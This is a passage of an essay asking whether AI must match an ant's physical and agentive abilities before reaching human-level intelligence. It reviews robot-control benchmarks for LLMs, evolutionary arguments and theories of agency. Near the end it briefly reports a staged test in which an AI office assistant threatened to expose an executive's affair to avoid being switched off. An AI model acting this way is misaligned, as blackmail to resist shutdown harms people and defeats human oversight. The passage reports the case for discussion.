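Since 2025, researchers have also tried letting an LLM control a robot directly. If an LLM could learn to control any robot, it might gain the ant's abilities without anyone having to develop them separately.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on delivering butter in an office. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems made by others. The robot was essentially a vacuum cleaner with cameras, a laser scanner and a map. Its own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, and the LLM only chose from actions such as "drive", "rotate", "take photo" and "go to these coordinates". Each model tried each of six tasks five times. For comparison, three people who had not seen the building steered the robot through the same interface.

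The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs (12 out of 30), while the people averaged 95%. In one task the person who wanted the butter had moved, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. No model ever managed this, though the people always did. In another, the robot could travel at most 4 m at a time, so the model had to split the route into stages. Models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target even when a wall was in the way. One model scored 60% on this task, which the researchers attributed to luck.

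Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* gives an example of how uneven machines' abilities are. The robot could solve maths questions that nobody at the company could, but when they asked it to clean the office, it kept driving off the stairs. An ant would be much less likely to fall, and would survive if it did.

*Butter-Bench* is now a year old, and every model in it is out of date. Newer LLMs are much better at controlling robots and can do so without the ready-made actions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs set exactly where a robot's two grippers should go at each move. They used *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and sorting objects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for this, succeeded in 22.48% of trials on average. The best of the 40 models on the public leaderboard, all built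 to control robots, succeeded in 19.34%.

It is easy to read too much into this ranking. The other two LLMs in the test scored below 2%, so the result is about Astra more than about LLMs in general. The LLMs also received a written description of each task that the robot models did not. And Astra's average hides big differences:

| RoboDojo task type | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model |
|---|---|---|
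| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra is good at working out what to do but bad at doing it precisely. It failed every time it tried to insert tubes into a rack, while the best robot model succeeded 59% of the time. In one trial, it knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block.

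Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration of each of 34 tasks, with the objects arranged differently from the test. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new arrangement.

Astra, however, sometimes coped with a change in how it moved, which the ants on stilts could not do. The researchers secretly reversed the directions of its movements, so that a command to go forwards made the arm go backwards. Astra still picked up the right object in four of eight arrangements, all of which it had solved under normal conditions. In one of these, it wrote that it had got forwards and backwards the wrong way round. But eight tries are very few, and the robot received a report after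 each move on how far it had landed from its target, while the ants had no way to check until they reached the place where the nest should have been.

The researchers then moved to real robots, and Astra clearly failed the test of whether a machine can keep itself intact. They had to stop because it kept giving unreasonable or dangerous commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

Other teams have had better results. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on a real two-armed robot, with software that limited how far an arm could move at once. Each model had 20 tries at each of six tasks, including stacking bowls and capping a pen, with at most 40 actions per try. The best models scored 45–48%, counting partial progress, but seldom finished a task. They usually identified the right next step, then ran out of actions or made a mistake they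 could not undo, such as squeezing the pen cap so that it shot out of reach. When the task was to stand bottles up, the nine models together stood up one bottle in 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two.

The same team found that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That is fast, but a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum, so the doubling cannot continue for long. GPT-6 Astra also marked the attempts, including its own. Leet and colleagues suggest that LLMs may one day control robots about as well as specialised models do, which seems plausible for tabletop tasks.

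What goes wrong most often is the grip. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, went through Astra's attempts on 12 benchmarks one action at a time. Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object or the wrong order. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failures, but from only about a third of those that depended on precise alignment. In nearly one in ten of the failed grasps, it was carrying on with an empty gripper because it had not noticed that it was holding nothing. (Astra did the marking here too, although people checked a sample of 400 actions and mostly agreed.)

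LLMs do worse at controlling robots when the tasks are bigger and the bodies more complicated. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading LLMs failed all 25 tasks in a simulated test of realistic physical work. On 25 easier tasks, the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 32% of the time, and success fell as the robots had more joints to control. This suggests that an LLM would struggle to control a body with as many joints as an ant's.

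The other problem is that real surroundings keep changing while a model computes its next action. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 trials that required it to remember what it had seen, and that it equalled or beat the human score on 13 of 16 tasks. But the simulator paused each time the model computed its next action. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra missed a moving object on a conveyor belt.

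However, an LLM can write a program to control a robot's movements instead of making each one itself. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic asked its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, to connect to a robot dog and program it to fetch a beach ball. Claude finished four of the steps in under ten minutes, whereas a team of employees using an older Claude had needed three hours. It then failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but lacked the control to bring it all the way back, a kind of task that desert ants do every day when they take dead flies home.

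*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such systems, includes a more successful one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded in 89% of trials on ten real tasks that involved putting an object into a container, while a version of π0.5 trained on the same 164 demonstrations succeeded in 39%. So LLM-based systems are already quite reliable at simple, slow tasks with a fixed robot arm. They fail when a task requires speed, precision and control of a complicated body all at once.

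### All six at once

The table gives the best result among these machines for each of the six abilities.

| Ability | Machine result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the way home | AntBot (2019) missed by about 0.7% of the distance; the Delft drone (2024) followed routes of up to 100 m | AntBot walked up to about 14 m; neither was looking for anything |
| Moving over unknown ground | ANYmal (2022) finished an hour-long Alpine hike at a hiker's pace | Its controller did not choose the route |
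| Learning from few trials | The Delft drone (2024) learned a route in one flight | It learned only routes; one demonstration made Astra worse at handling objects |
| Finding its own energy | EcoBot-III (2010) fed itself for seven days | Its enclosure supplied the food and water |
| Keeping itself intact | Cully and colleagues' robot (2015) walked again within two minutes of damage | A computer had worked out thousands of gaits in advance; it faced no heat or enemies |
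| Working with others | Rubenstein's 1,024 robots (2014) formed shapes without a leader | People supplied the shape; the robots shared no food or labour |

Step 2 is therefore true, but for different reasons for different abilities. Machines already do some of them about as well as an ant, at least for a while. AntBot gets home accurately over short distances, and two years before ChatGPT existed, someone could reasonably have argued that homing on this scale was solved. ANYmal can handle mountain terrain.

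Machines fail at finding energy even as a single ability, because no robot in the table can go into an ordinary field, recognise something it can use as fuel and live on it. They also partly fail at looking after themselves. A robot can recover from a broken leg, but Astra damaged equipment and LLMs drove robots down stairs, which suggests that today's most capable models are poor at judging what will harm the body they control.

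Machines fall furthest short of an ant in combining abilities. AntBot cannot learn a route, the Delft drone cannot walk or carry food, and ANYmal does not find its own energy supply. *Neural Brain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for robots, lists adaptability, integration and energy efficiency as the main weaknesses of current approaches, and a self-sufficient machine would need all three. An ant worker switches between its abilities as needed for weeks without human intervention, whereas the laundry robot needed help 8% of the time, or more than four hours over seven eight-hour days.

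Few people have seriously tried to build the combination, so it may not be beyond today's engineering. One machine lacks fuel, another lacks a precise grip, and the simulated fly has no reason to move, so the results don't fit neatly with the idea that machines lack one particular thing that every ant has.

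## Whether animal-level skill must come before human-level intelligence

No machine has all of an ant's skills, but this matters for AGI only if human-level intelligence requires them. Step 3 of the argument from the ant is the claim that it does. The best-known defender of this step is Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s.

### Brooks's argument from evolutionary time

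Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, looks at how long different stages of evolution took. The table gives some of his dates, and the last column scales the 3.5 billion years to one calendar year.

| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | On a one-year calendar |
|---|---|---|
| First single-celled life | 3.5 billion | 1 January |
| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion | 15 April |
| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million | 4 November |
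| Insects | 450 million | 15 November |
| Mammals | 250 million | 5 December |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 30 December |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 31 December, 5:45 pm |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 31 December, 11:57 pm |
| Writing | under 5,000 | the last 45 seconds |

On these dates, life took 3.05 of its 3.5 billion years, or 87%, to get as far as insects. Brooks concludes that problem solving, language and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defines that essence as the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He argues that this part took most of evolution's time and is therefore much harder than the rest.

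Brooks gave much the same argument in "Intelligence without Representation" in 1991, where he imagined researchers in the 1890s who want to build a flying machine and get a ride in a modern Boeing 747. They go home and copy the seats and windows, because those are what they saw, and never find out what keeps the plane up. He thought AI researchers who studied chess and logic were making the same mistake.

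Some of his dates are wrong (dinosaurs appeared nearly 100 million years later than he thought), but the dates for the first life and the first insects are close enough for his purpose.

### What the 87% measures

For most of the 87%, a span of nearly three billion years before the first vertebrates, almost all life was microscopic and nothing had a brain. Evolution had to produce photosynthesis, cells with nuclei and bodies made of many cells, but an engineer can skip all of that.

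It makes more sense to start counting when animals already had nerve cells, which they certainly did by the time of the first vertebrates. Brooks's own dates put insects 100 million years after the first vertebrates, and humans almost 450 million years after insects. The period before insects is then 18% of the total, and the period between insects and humans is 82%. If time measured difficulty, getting from an insect to a human would be the hard part.

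Ants are also much younger than insects as a whole. They probably appeared about 140 million years ago, after the first mammals and in the last 4% of Brooks's timeline. So part of what makes ants impressive evolved during the period Brooks treats as easy, although path integration is probably older than ants, since some crabs do it too.

A trait spreads when it helps animals reproduce, whether or not it leads towards intelligence. A long wait for a trait may therefore mean only that its benefits didn't yet outweigh its drawbacks, or that conditions were wrong. For example, many biologists think that large, active animals couldn't evolve until there was more oxygen. Counting generations instead of years would strengthen Brooks's argument, because microbes can divide within hours, but most of the improvement over those generations was in the microbes' chemistry.

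Another problem is that the evolutionary dates can only be studied by beings whose own planet produced intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten Earth-like planets or on almost none of them, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their work. Shulman and Bostrom were discussing a different argument, that engineers should be able to build intelligence because blind evolution produced it, but the problem also affects Brooks's argument.

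The physicist Brandon Carter had worked out in the 1980s what this does to timing. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than the time T for which a planet stays habitable. Almost every planet fails. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time,

average time per step = T ÷ (n + 1)

This formula doesn't depend on how hard each step is. Suppose one step normally takes 10 times as long as the time available on a planet, and another takes 1,000 times as long. Both steps would happen on only about one planet in 20,000, and on those planets each would take about a third of the available time on average. From these similar durations, the inhabitants might conclude that the steps were equally hard, although one was a hundred times harder.

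The same model gives the chance that a hard step happens to go quickly:

chance that a hard step takes less than time x = 1 − (1 − x/T)^n

Brooks's argument works much better for the stretch from the predecessors of the great apes to humans than for the stretch from insects to humans. If T is 4.5 billion years (Brooks's 3.5 billion plus roughly another billion before the sun makes the Earth too hot) and there are five hard steps, a hard step would take less than 450 million years 41% of the time. The stretch from insects to humans could therefore easily include something that evolution almost never manages. But a hard step would take less than 18 million years only 2% of the time, so the stretch from the predecessors of the great apes to humans probably was easy for evolution, as Brooks says.

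Other clever animals partly support the insect version. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved much of their intelligence separately from us, and we would be here to ask the question whether or not they had. They are therefore fair evidence, and they suggest that getting from a very simple nervous system to a clever animal, though not one that can do mathematics, is not absurdly unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

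### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made the best-known version of Brooks's point in 1988. He wrote that computers could already match adults at draughts and some intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution refined them over a very long time, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

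People often cite Moravec's paradox to support the far-off view, but Moravec made two separate claims. The first is that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning. The second is that reasoning works only because perception and movement support it. Step 3 depends on the second claim. The first claim alone is evidence against step 3 as a claim about engineering, because if reasoning is easier to build, engineers may well finish it first.

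*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest modern statement of the second claim. Its 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern neural networks. They argue that most of the work of developing general AI can be done by matching what animals perceive and do, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". They propose an "embodied Turing test" for each species. An artificial beaver, either a robot or a simulation, would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour, including its dam-building, from a real beaver's. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates.

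The paper is also a request for funding for its authors' own field, and it came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It mentions that LLMs still struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense. Machines have since proved new theorems, but nobody has built one with a beaver's skills. Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, said in 2023 that superhuman AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, so he evidently didn't think AI would first need a long period of catching up with animals.

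LeCun has continued to compare AI with animals. In 2024, when a researcher left OpenAI with a warning about controlling machines smarter than people, he replied that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat. He has also pointed out that a cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. The largest LLMs have about as many weights, so he doesn't think size explains why a cat understands the physical world better.

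Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He described language as a thin veneer on top. Unlike most people who make such comparisons, Sutton does not find them reassuring, and he argued in the same interview that digital intelligence will inevitably succeed us.

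Sutton may be right about understanding, but engineers often build things before they understand how nature does them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in response to the interview. He wrote that LLMs are more like ghosts than animals, and that they start out by imitating what people have written. On this view, squirrels and LLMs have different kinds of intelligence, and there is no reason to expect an LLM to acquire a squirrel's skills before it reaches human-level intelligence.

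A defender of step 3 can reply that reasoning may still depend on perception and movement, and that LLMs benefit from these indirectly because they learn from text written by people with bodies. This seems right for everyday knowledge. An LLM can correctly say that glasses break when they fall because people have dropped them and written about it. But if LLMs can get this benefit from text, engineers don't need to build perception and movement themselves, and step 3 no longer gives any reason to think that AGI is far off.

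### Whether thinking needs a body

Brooks's main evidence that reasoning needs a physical foundation came from robots. He considers the objection that symbols were evolution's key invention, so engineers could start there and skip the earlier stages. He replies that robots which relied on symbols performed worse than robots built his way. That was a good reason in 1990 to build robots his way, but it doesn't show that a program needs a physical foundation to prove theorems, a task that doesn't involve moving around.

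In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Rodney Brooks argues that researchers would be unfair to elephants if they ignored the animals' intelligence for lack of chess skills. It would be equally unfair to dismiss a chess player for failing to live like an elephant.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins have adapted the title of Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* for a forthcoming book chapter, which Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) summarises under the same name. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that an examiner might ask a machine for a sonnet, and ChatGPT can now write one. Tellex and Watkins still regard LLMs as very sophisticated calculators for words, and reject Turing's idea that a test of language alone, without a body, is sufficient to establish intelligence.

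*Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) gives the example of a Star Wars chess set that Tellex bought for her nephew. They couldn't tell which figures were which, and neither could ChatGPT when she showed it a photograph. Tellex and her nephew then picked up the pieces and found a chess symbol on the base of each one. ChatGPT could only ask for clarification, because it couldn't pick anything up.

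This is a real limitation, but it is in ChatGPT's ability to act physically rather than its ability to reason. A person looking at the same photograph would also have to ask. Supporting step 3 would require evidence that systems without bodies reason worse because they have no bodies, and the chess set doesn't provide that. Tellex and Watkins write that the boundary has moved since 1990, and that ChatGPT cannot take such actions "at least not yet". Within months of their post, researchers were using LLMs to control robot arms, though clumsily.

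Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They say most of these require grounding, which means that symbols get their meaning from something outside the symbols that gives consistent feedback. A body provides grounding, but so could a digital environment. An agent whose program crashes learns that it made a mistake, just as an ant does when it falls down a slope.

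To illustrate this, they imagine an LLM agent that operates on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It writes and sells small programs, compares how much each line of work earns, and does more of whatever pays. It has to learn from experience and work out cause and effect without a body.

However, the agent has a human helper who transfers money and gets it past checks for bots. Ma and Narayanan also assume that energy and computing power are practically free, an advantage an ant doesn't have. So they may have shown that a mind doesn't need its own body, but their agent still depends on people who have bodies. They also concede that AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich enough digital environment is hard to build. Their conclusion follows fairly directly from their definition, and they admit that other definitions could lead to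 different conclusions.

Another difficulty for step 3 is that methods that work for an insect may not work for more intelligent creatures. Brooks's robots had almost no internal picture of the world, and he considered this a strength because the world itself is always up to date. Steels's *Intelligence with Representation* agrees that many kinds of perception and movement may not need such pictures, but argues that higher forms of thought depend crucially on them. If Steels is right, engineers could match all of an ant's abilities and still have most of the work toward human-level intelligence left to do.

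### The first step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising AI researchers for assuming that early success would continue. He called this assumption the first step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Someone who climbs a hill gets higher, but has no reason to think that further climbing will take him to the sky. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

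Defenders of the view that AGI is far off cite Dreyfus's warning in response to rising benchmark scores, and the warning is fair. Rising scores don't show whether an obstacle lies ahead, so the warning makes forecasts of AGI in three years and in fifty years both less certain.

The objection that a successful first step doesn't guarantee the last applies equally to the route through animals. Zador and colleagues expect that once an AI system can reproduce one species, adapting it to others, even humans, "may be straightforward". They treat one species as the first step and assume the last will succeed too. Brooks more or less tested the idea in 1993, when he went from robot insects straight to Cog, a humanoid robot meant to develop something like the abilities of a small child. Dreyfus later complained that Cog had ended up in a museum without achieving its goals, and that nobody involved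 had published an explanation.

### The computing power of an insect brain

The hardware version of the argument from the ant is Lemire's point that machines must lack something other than computing power. It is easy to check roughly:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second

The formula assumes that each signal at each synapse takes a computer one operation. The FlyWire map of a fruit fly has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or 360 per neuron. An ant with 90,000 neurons and the same ratio would have about 32 million synapses. Lemire's figure for a honeybee is about a billion.

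The firing rate is the least certain number. Zador and colleagues write that even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, and that neurons in the mammalian cortex may typically fire less than once a second. Insect neurons may fire at different rates, so the table uses three values.

| Brain | At 1 signal per second | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 32 million operations | 320 million | 3.2 billion |
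| Fruit fly | 50 million | 500 million | 5 billion |
| Honeybee | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card released in 2025, can do about 105 trillion operations per second. That is enough to run more than 300,000 ant brains on the middle estimate, or about a thousand bee brains on the highest. Real synapses are too complicated to capture in a single operation, but even if each signal took a thousand operations, the card could run about 30 ant brains at the highest firing rate. In practice it would manage fewer, because it would spend much of its time fetching data from memory. Still, Philip Shiu's simplified model of a whole fly brain runs on a laptop.

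On the middle estimate, an ant's brain is about a thousand times more energy-efficient per operation than the card. The card draws up to 575 watts, whereas the largest harvester ant brains that Perl and colleagues measured used 1.64 millionths of a watt. This difference in efficiency is a serious obstacle to building an ant-sized machine. But at the card's efficiency, 320 million operations per second would take only about two thousandths of a watt, which any robot the size of AntBot could spare.

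Simple insect-like behaviour needs far less than this. Brooks describes Squirt, a 50-gram robot that hid in dark corners and, once it was quiet, moved towards where it had last heard a noise. Its whole control program took 1,300 bytes. Two of his other robots, which chased moving objects without hitting them, each ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

Forecasters who relied on computing power expected insect-level machines to arrive long before now. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing $1,000 would buy, and his curve reached the level of one insect brain around 2000. Moravec thought that the mobile robots of the 1990s already ran on insect-scale computers. In 1999 he predicted robots with the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

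The hardware came roughly on time. A good home computer in 2000 could do about a billion operations per second, which is enough to match an ant or a fly on the middle estimate. But the expected lizard-level robot did not follow. In 2010 the most popular home robot was the Roomba, which navigated largely by bumping into things. So the hardware version of the argument is right that something other than computing power was missing, though this could be a scientific idea or simply a reason to build such a robot.

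### Whether anyone has tried

Nobody has built an artificial ant, but if few people have tried, that is weak evidence that the problem is deep. Companies have had good reason not to try. Customers want a robot that takes orders and returns to its charger, and a machine that wandered off to find its own fuel and pursue its own goals would be mostly a nuisance to them.

Some researchers have tried to combine at least part of an ant's abilities in one machine. In 1990 Brooks was building Attila, a six-legged robot that was supposed to scramble over rough ground for about 30 minutes and then recharge from its solar cells for about four and a half hours. That would have covered two of an ant's six abilities, but Brooks then moved on to humanoid robots and robot vacuum cleaners.

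OpenWorm is a project, run largely by volunteers, to simulate a nematode, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986 and the project began in 2011, but nobody has yet produced a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. The hardware is plainly sufficient. The gap is mostly in biological knowledge, such as how strong each connection is and how the worm's chemistry changes it. Someone who wants only to match an animal's abilities, rather than copy the animal, does not need this knowledge.

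Investors have funded work on single abilities, and nobody seems to have spent similar amounts on a machine that could live in a field. James Marshall, the bee researcher, co-founded Opteran, which sells navigation software based on insect brains and raised about £10 million in 2022. Physical Intelligence, whose robots fold laundry, raised $600 million in a single round in 2025.

But lack of effort cannot explain everything. Walking and handling objects are a large part of what an ant does, and people have worked on both for a long time. Brooks notes in a more recent essay that research groups have built humanoids for decades and that the field has had its own journal since 2004. In 1961, Heinrich Ernst already found it very hard to get a robot to manipulate objects. After all that work and a lot of money, robots still drop things and close their grippers on nothing, so the obstacle to skilled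 hands does seem to be software, along with the lack of better touch sensors.

The missed dates therefore have two explanations. People have tried precise handling and found it hard. So few have tried living off the land or combining all six abilities that nobody can tell whether those are hard too.

### A part of AGI, a cause of it or a sign of it

People who say that animal-level skill "comes first" may mean that it is part of AGI, that AGI will come from building it, or that it shows how close AGI is. Each claim needs different evidence.

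Whether AGI requires an ant's skills depends mostly on the definition. It does if AGI includes physical skill. If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, most of the six abilities are not required. Finding the way home is arguably cognitive, but small robots can already do it. Learning from few trials is the ability that matters, because a person starting a new desk job needs it every day. This is a good reason to look at how machines learn, including machines without bodies.

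The argument that AGI is far off depends most on the claim that animal-level skill is a cause of AGI, because only then would engineers have to match the skill of an ant first. The evidence is mostly against this claim. Machines learned to program and prove theorems without learning to forage, so engineers found another route to whatever those abilities require. The claim could still be true of the abilities that LLMs lack, but someone would have to show which of those abilities depend on animal-level skill, and how.

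The weaker claim that studying animals has helped AI a good deal holds up better. Zador and colleagues point out that research on the visual system of cats inspired the networks that first made computers good at recognising images, and that studies of animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. Engineers did not have to build a machine that could do everything the animal could in either case.

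Animal-level skill has been a poor indicator of progress towards AGI. It would be useful only if machines' physical skills and reasoning improved together, and for decades they didn't. The robot AntBot, which couldn't reason, walked home accurately in 2019, and LLMs have since learned to reason without being able to walk.

GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat purpose-built robot models on RoboDojo. This is only one result in a simulator, but it suggests that general ability can bring some physical skill with it, which may weaken the case that AGI is far off. If AI systems also take over much of engineering, the first ant-level machine could easily come after AGI.

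## Whether language models are agents

Someone who gives up the claim about skills can still use the comparison with an ant to argue that machines lack goals of their own. An ant looks for food without being asked, whereas an LLM produces nothing until somebody prompts it. If human-level intelligence requires a goal of one's own, then rising test scores don't bring AGI any closer, and a system with no goals won't take over either.

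### Constantin's three requirements

Sarah Constantin made a detailed argument of this kind in April 2023, in the essay where she put AGI with goals of its own more than ten years away. She accepted that such an AI could be very dangerous, but argued that nobody knew how to build one, because an agent needs three things that current research was unlikely to provide.

An agent needs an internal model of what exists and how it behaves, as well as knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

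It also has to reason about causes. To act towards a goal, it must know what would happen if it did something, and a system can predict well without knowing this. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days, but on 80% of the days when a barometer's needle is low. Then

chance of rain if you see a low needle = 80%

chance of rain if you push the needle down yourself = 30%

A system that had only ever observed barometers would learn how likely rain is when the needle points low, but not whether moving the needle changes the chance of rain. If its goal was to make it rain, it might try moving the needle.

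Finally, an agent has to be able to keep its goals when it changes how it describes the world. In 1940 the chemist George de Hevesy hid two gold Nobel medals from the German troops occupying Copenhagen by dissolving them in acid and leaving the orange liquid on a laboratory shelf. The shiny yellow metal was gone, but de Hevesy knew the gold atoms were still in the liquid, and he recovered the gold after the war. His goal of keeping the gold safe made sense whether he thought of gold as a shiny metal or as a kind of atom. A program with the goal of protecting shiny yellow metal has no obvious way to apply that goal to atoms. Constantin pointed out that a chess engine trained on one format for the board generally can't use what it has learned when the board is in another format.

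### What she withdrew and what she kept

In *Rethinking AI*, apparently written in 2024, Constantin says she no longer stands by her earlier essay as written. Her argument had rested mostly on doubt that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, or even whatever makes an animal intelligent enough to survive. She now expects the industry to create, sooner or later, minds that are intelligent in every sense that people are.

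Most of her reasons concern the industry rather than the machines. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI while chatbots were an easier way to make money, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She had also assumed that researchers would ruin their careers by departing from the usual methods, but found that they could get funding. She concluded that because whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to make so much money, somebody will try the difficult approaches too.

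She kept two of her doubts. She still thinks mastering the physical world takes experiments, and offers to bet that every drug entering clinical trials will have been tested in cells or tissue in a laboratory before it was tested in animals. She also thinks goal-seeking involves something special that no model of the time had, though she doesn't fully understand what it is. It may include awareness of one's own existence, which an AI would need before it could reliably protect itself and gather resources.

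The far-off view now has much less support than the 2023 essay gave it. Constantin still says that something is missing, but she has dropped her reasons for expecting it to stay missing for long, and she gives no new date.

Her idea of agency also fits ants badly. She attributes agency to "humans and mammals", and an ant would probably fail her third requirement, since the ants on stilts did not adjust their home vector to their new legs. But ants protect themselves and gather resources, and few biologists would explain this by saying ants know they exist. So either this behavior doesn't require self-awareness, or ants have more of it than most people think.

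### Goals that come from staying alive

A biological version of the argument fits the ant better. Richard Meadows, who worried about AI takeover for years before changing his mind, makes it in a 2025 essay on his blog, Deep Dish. He separates agency from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve a broad range of problems. A pocket calculator, for example, solves problems without being an agent. He considers an amoeba an agent, though it has almost no intelligence, because it constantly works to keep itself from falling apart.

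Meadows relies on active inference, a theory in which living things keep predicting what they will sense and try to reduce the error. In a much simplified form,

error = (expected value − sensed value)²

A body that expects to be at 37°C but senses 38.5°C could remove the error by expecting 38.5°C from now on, or by sweating until it is back at 37°C. Only sweating changes the world to fit the prediction, and Meadows thinks action comes from making such changes. An LLM has no temperature or blood sugar to defend. Its mistakes don't threaten its existence, so it has nothing at stake and no reason to act. Since he believes a true AGI must have desires of its own, he concludes that LLMs are not on the way to it.

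Meadows does not share all of Constantin's original doubts. He writes that to keep getting better at predicting text, LLMs had to work out causes and build models of the world, which are two of her three requirements. AI agents can also do something like pushing the needle, which a text predictor cannot. They can learn about causes by changing a line in a program, running it and seeing what happens.

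Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a stricter biological argument:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
2. A thing has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself, as a cell does by producing the proteins and membranes it consists of.
3. An algorithm does not make itself. People supply its instructions, its data and its objective.
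4. So no algorithm has general intelligence, however large it is.

Jaeger argues that putting the algorithm in a robot would not help, because the robot would still have software separate from its body, which no organism has. He predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but step 1 is a definition. If AGI instead means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, a system could qualify without having chosen any of its goals. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. If they outdid people at almost all of them, he could still say that they lacked general intelligence, but people competing with them would be no better off.

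Ants are a problem for step 2. A worker ant forages because natural selection gave it that behaviour, not because it chose to, and a sterile worker that runs across a salt pan in dangerous heat is serving its colony more than trying to stay alive. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. But this means that a process outside the ant gave it its goals, partly for the benefit of others. Such goals look a lot like assigned ones, except that nobody intended them.

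### Agency as something people learn

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) uses "agency" in a more social sense, to mean the power to act in the real world. At work, this means planning with other people and understanding what they want. Humans take about 20 years to develop agency. At four or five, children begin to understand that others have minds of their own, remember past events, and play cooperatively. They cannot yet make plans with several levels or with alternatives in case something goes wrong, an ability that develops fully in adolescence.

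Mumford matches these stages to changes in the brain. The front part of the brain plans and starts movements, and the back part handles the senses. The long nerve fibres that connect the two work properly only once they have a layer of insulation, which grows fastest in the first five years of life and again in adolescence. He compares an LLM to the back part alone. He suggests connecting one central LLM to many planning modules, each learning a particular job as an apprentice does. He doubts that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, is the right way to build them.

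He gives two examples of what happens without such an apprenticeship. Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and an employee jokingly asked it for a tungsten cube. Claude ordered a supply of them, which did not sell. In a staged test, a model working as an office assistant found planted emails about a chief executive's affair, then threatened to reveal the affair when he planned to switch the model off.

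The twenty years that people take is a poor guide to how long machines would take, since machines can already read more in a few months than anyone could in a lifetime. Mumford gives no date either. His essay is more a warning than a reassurance, because he thinks AI systems with agency would have power but no understanding of nurturing. A machine could be a poor agent in his sense and be more dangerous for that reason.

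### Whether it matters whose goal it is

Meadows answers readers' many objections in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. One reader argues that it makes no difference whether an AI has goals of its own, as long as it behaves as if it had them. This is right as far as harm is concerned, because the same behavior does the same damage whether or not the goals are the AI's own.

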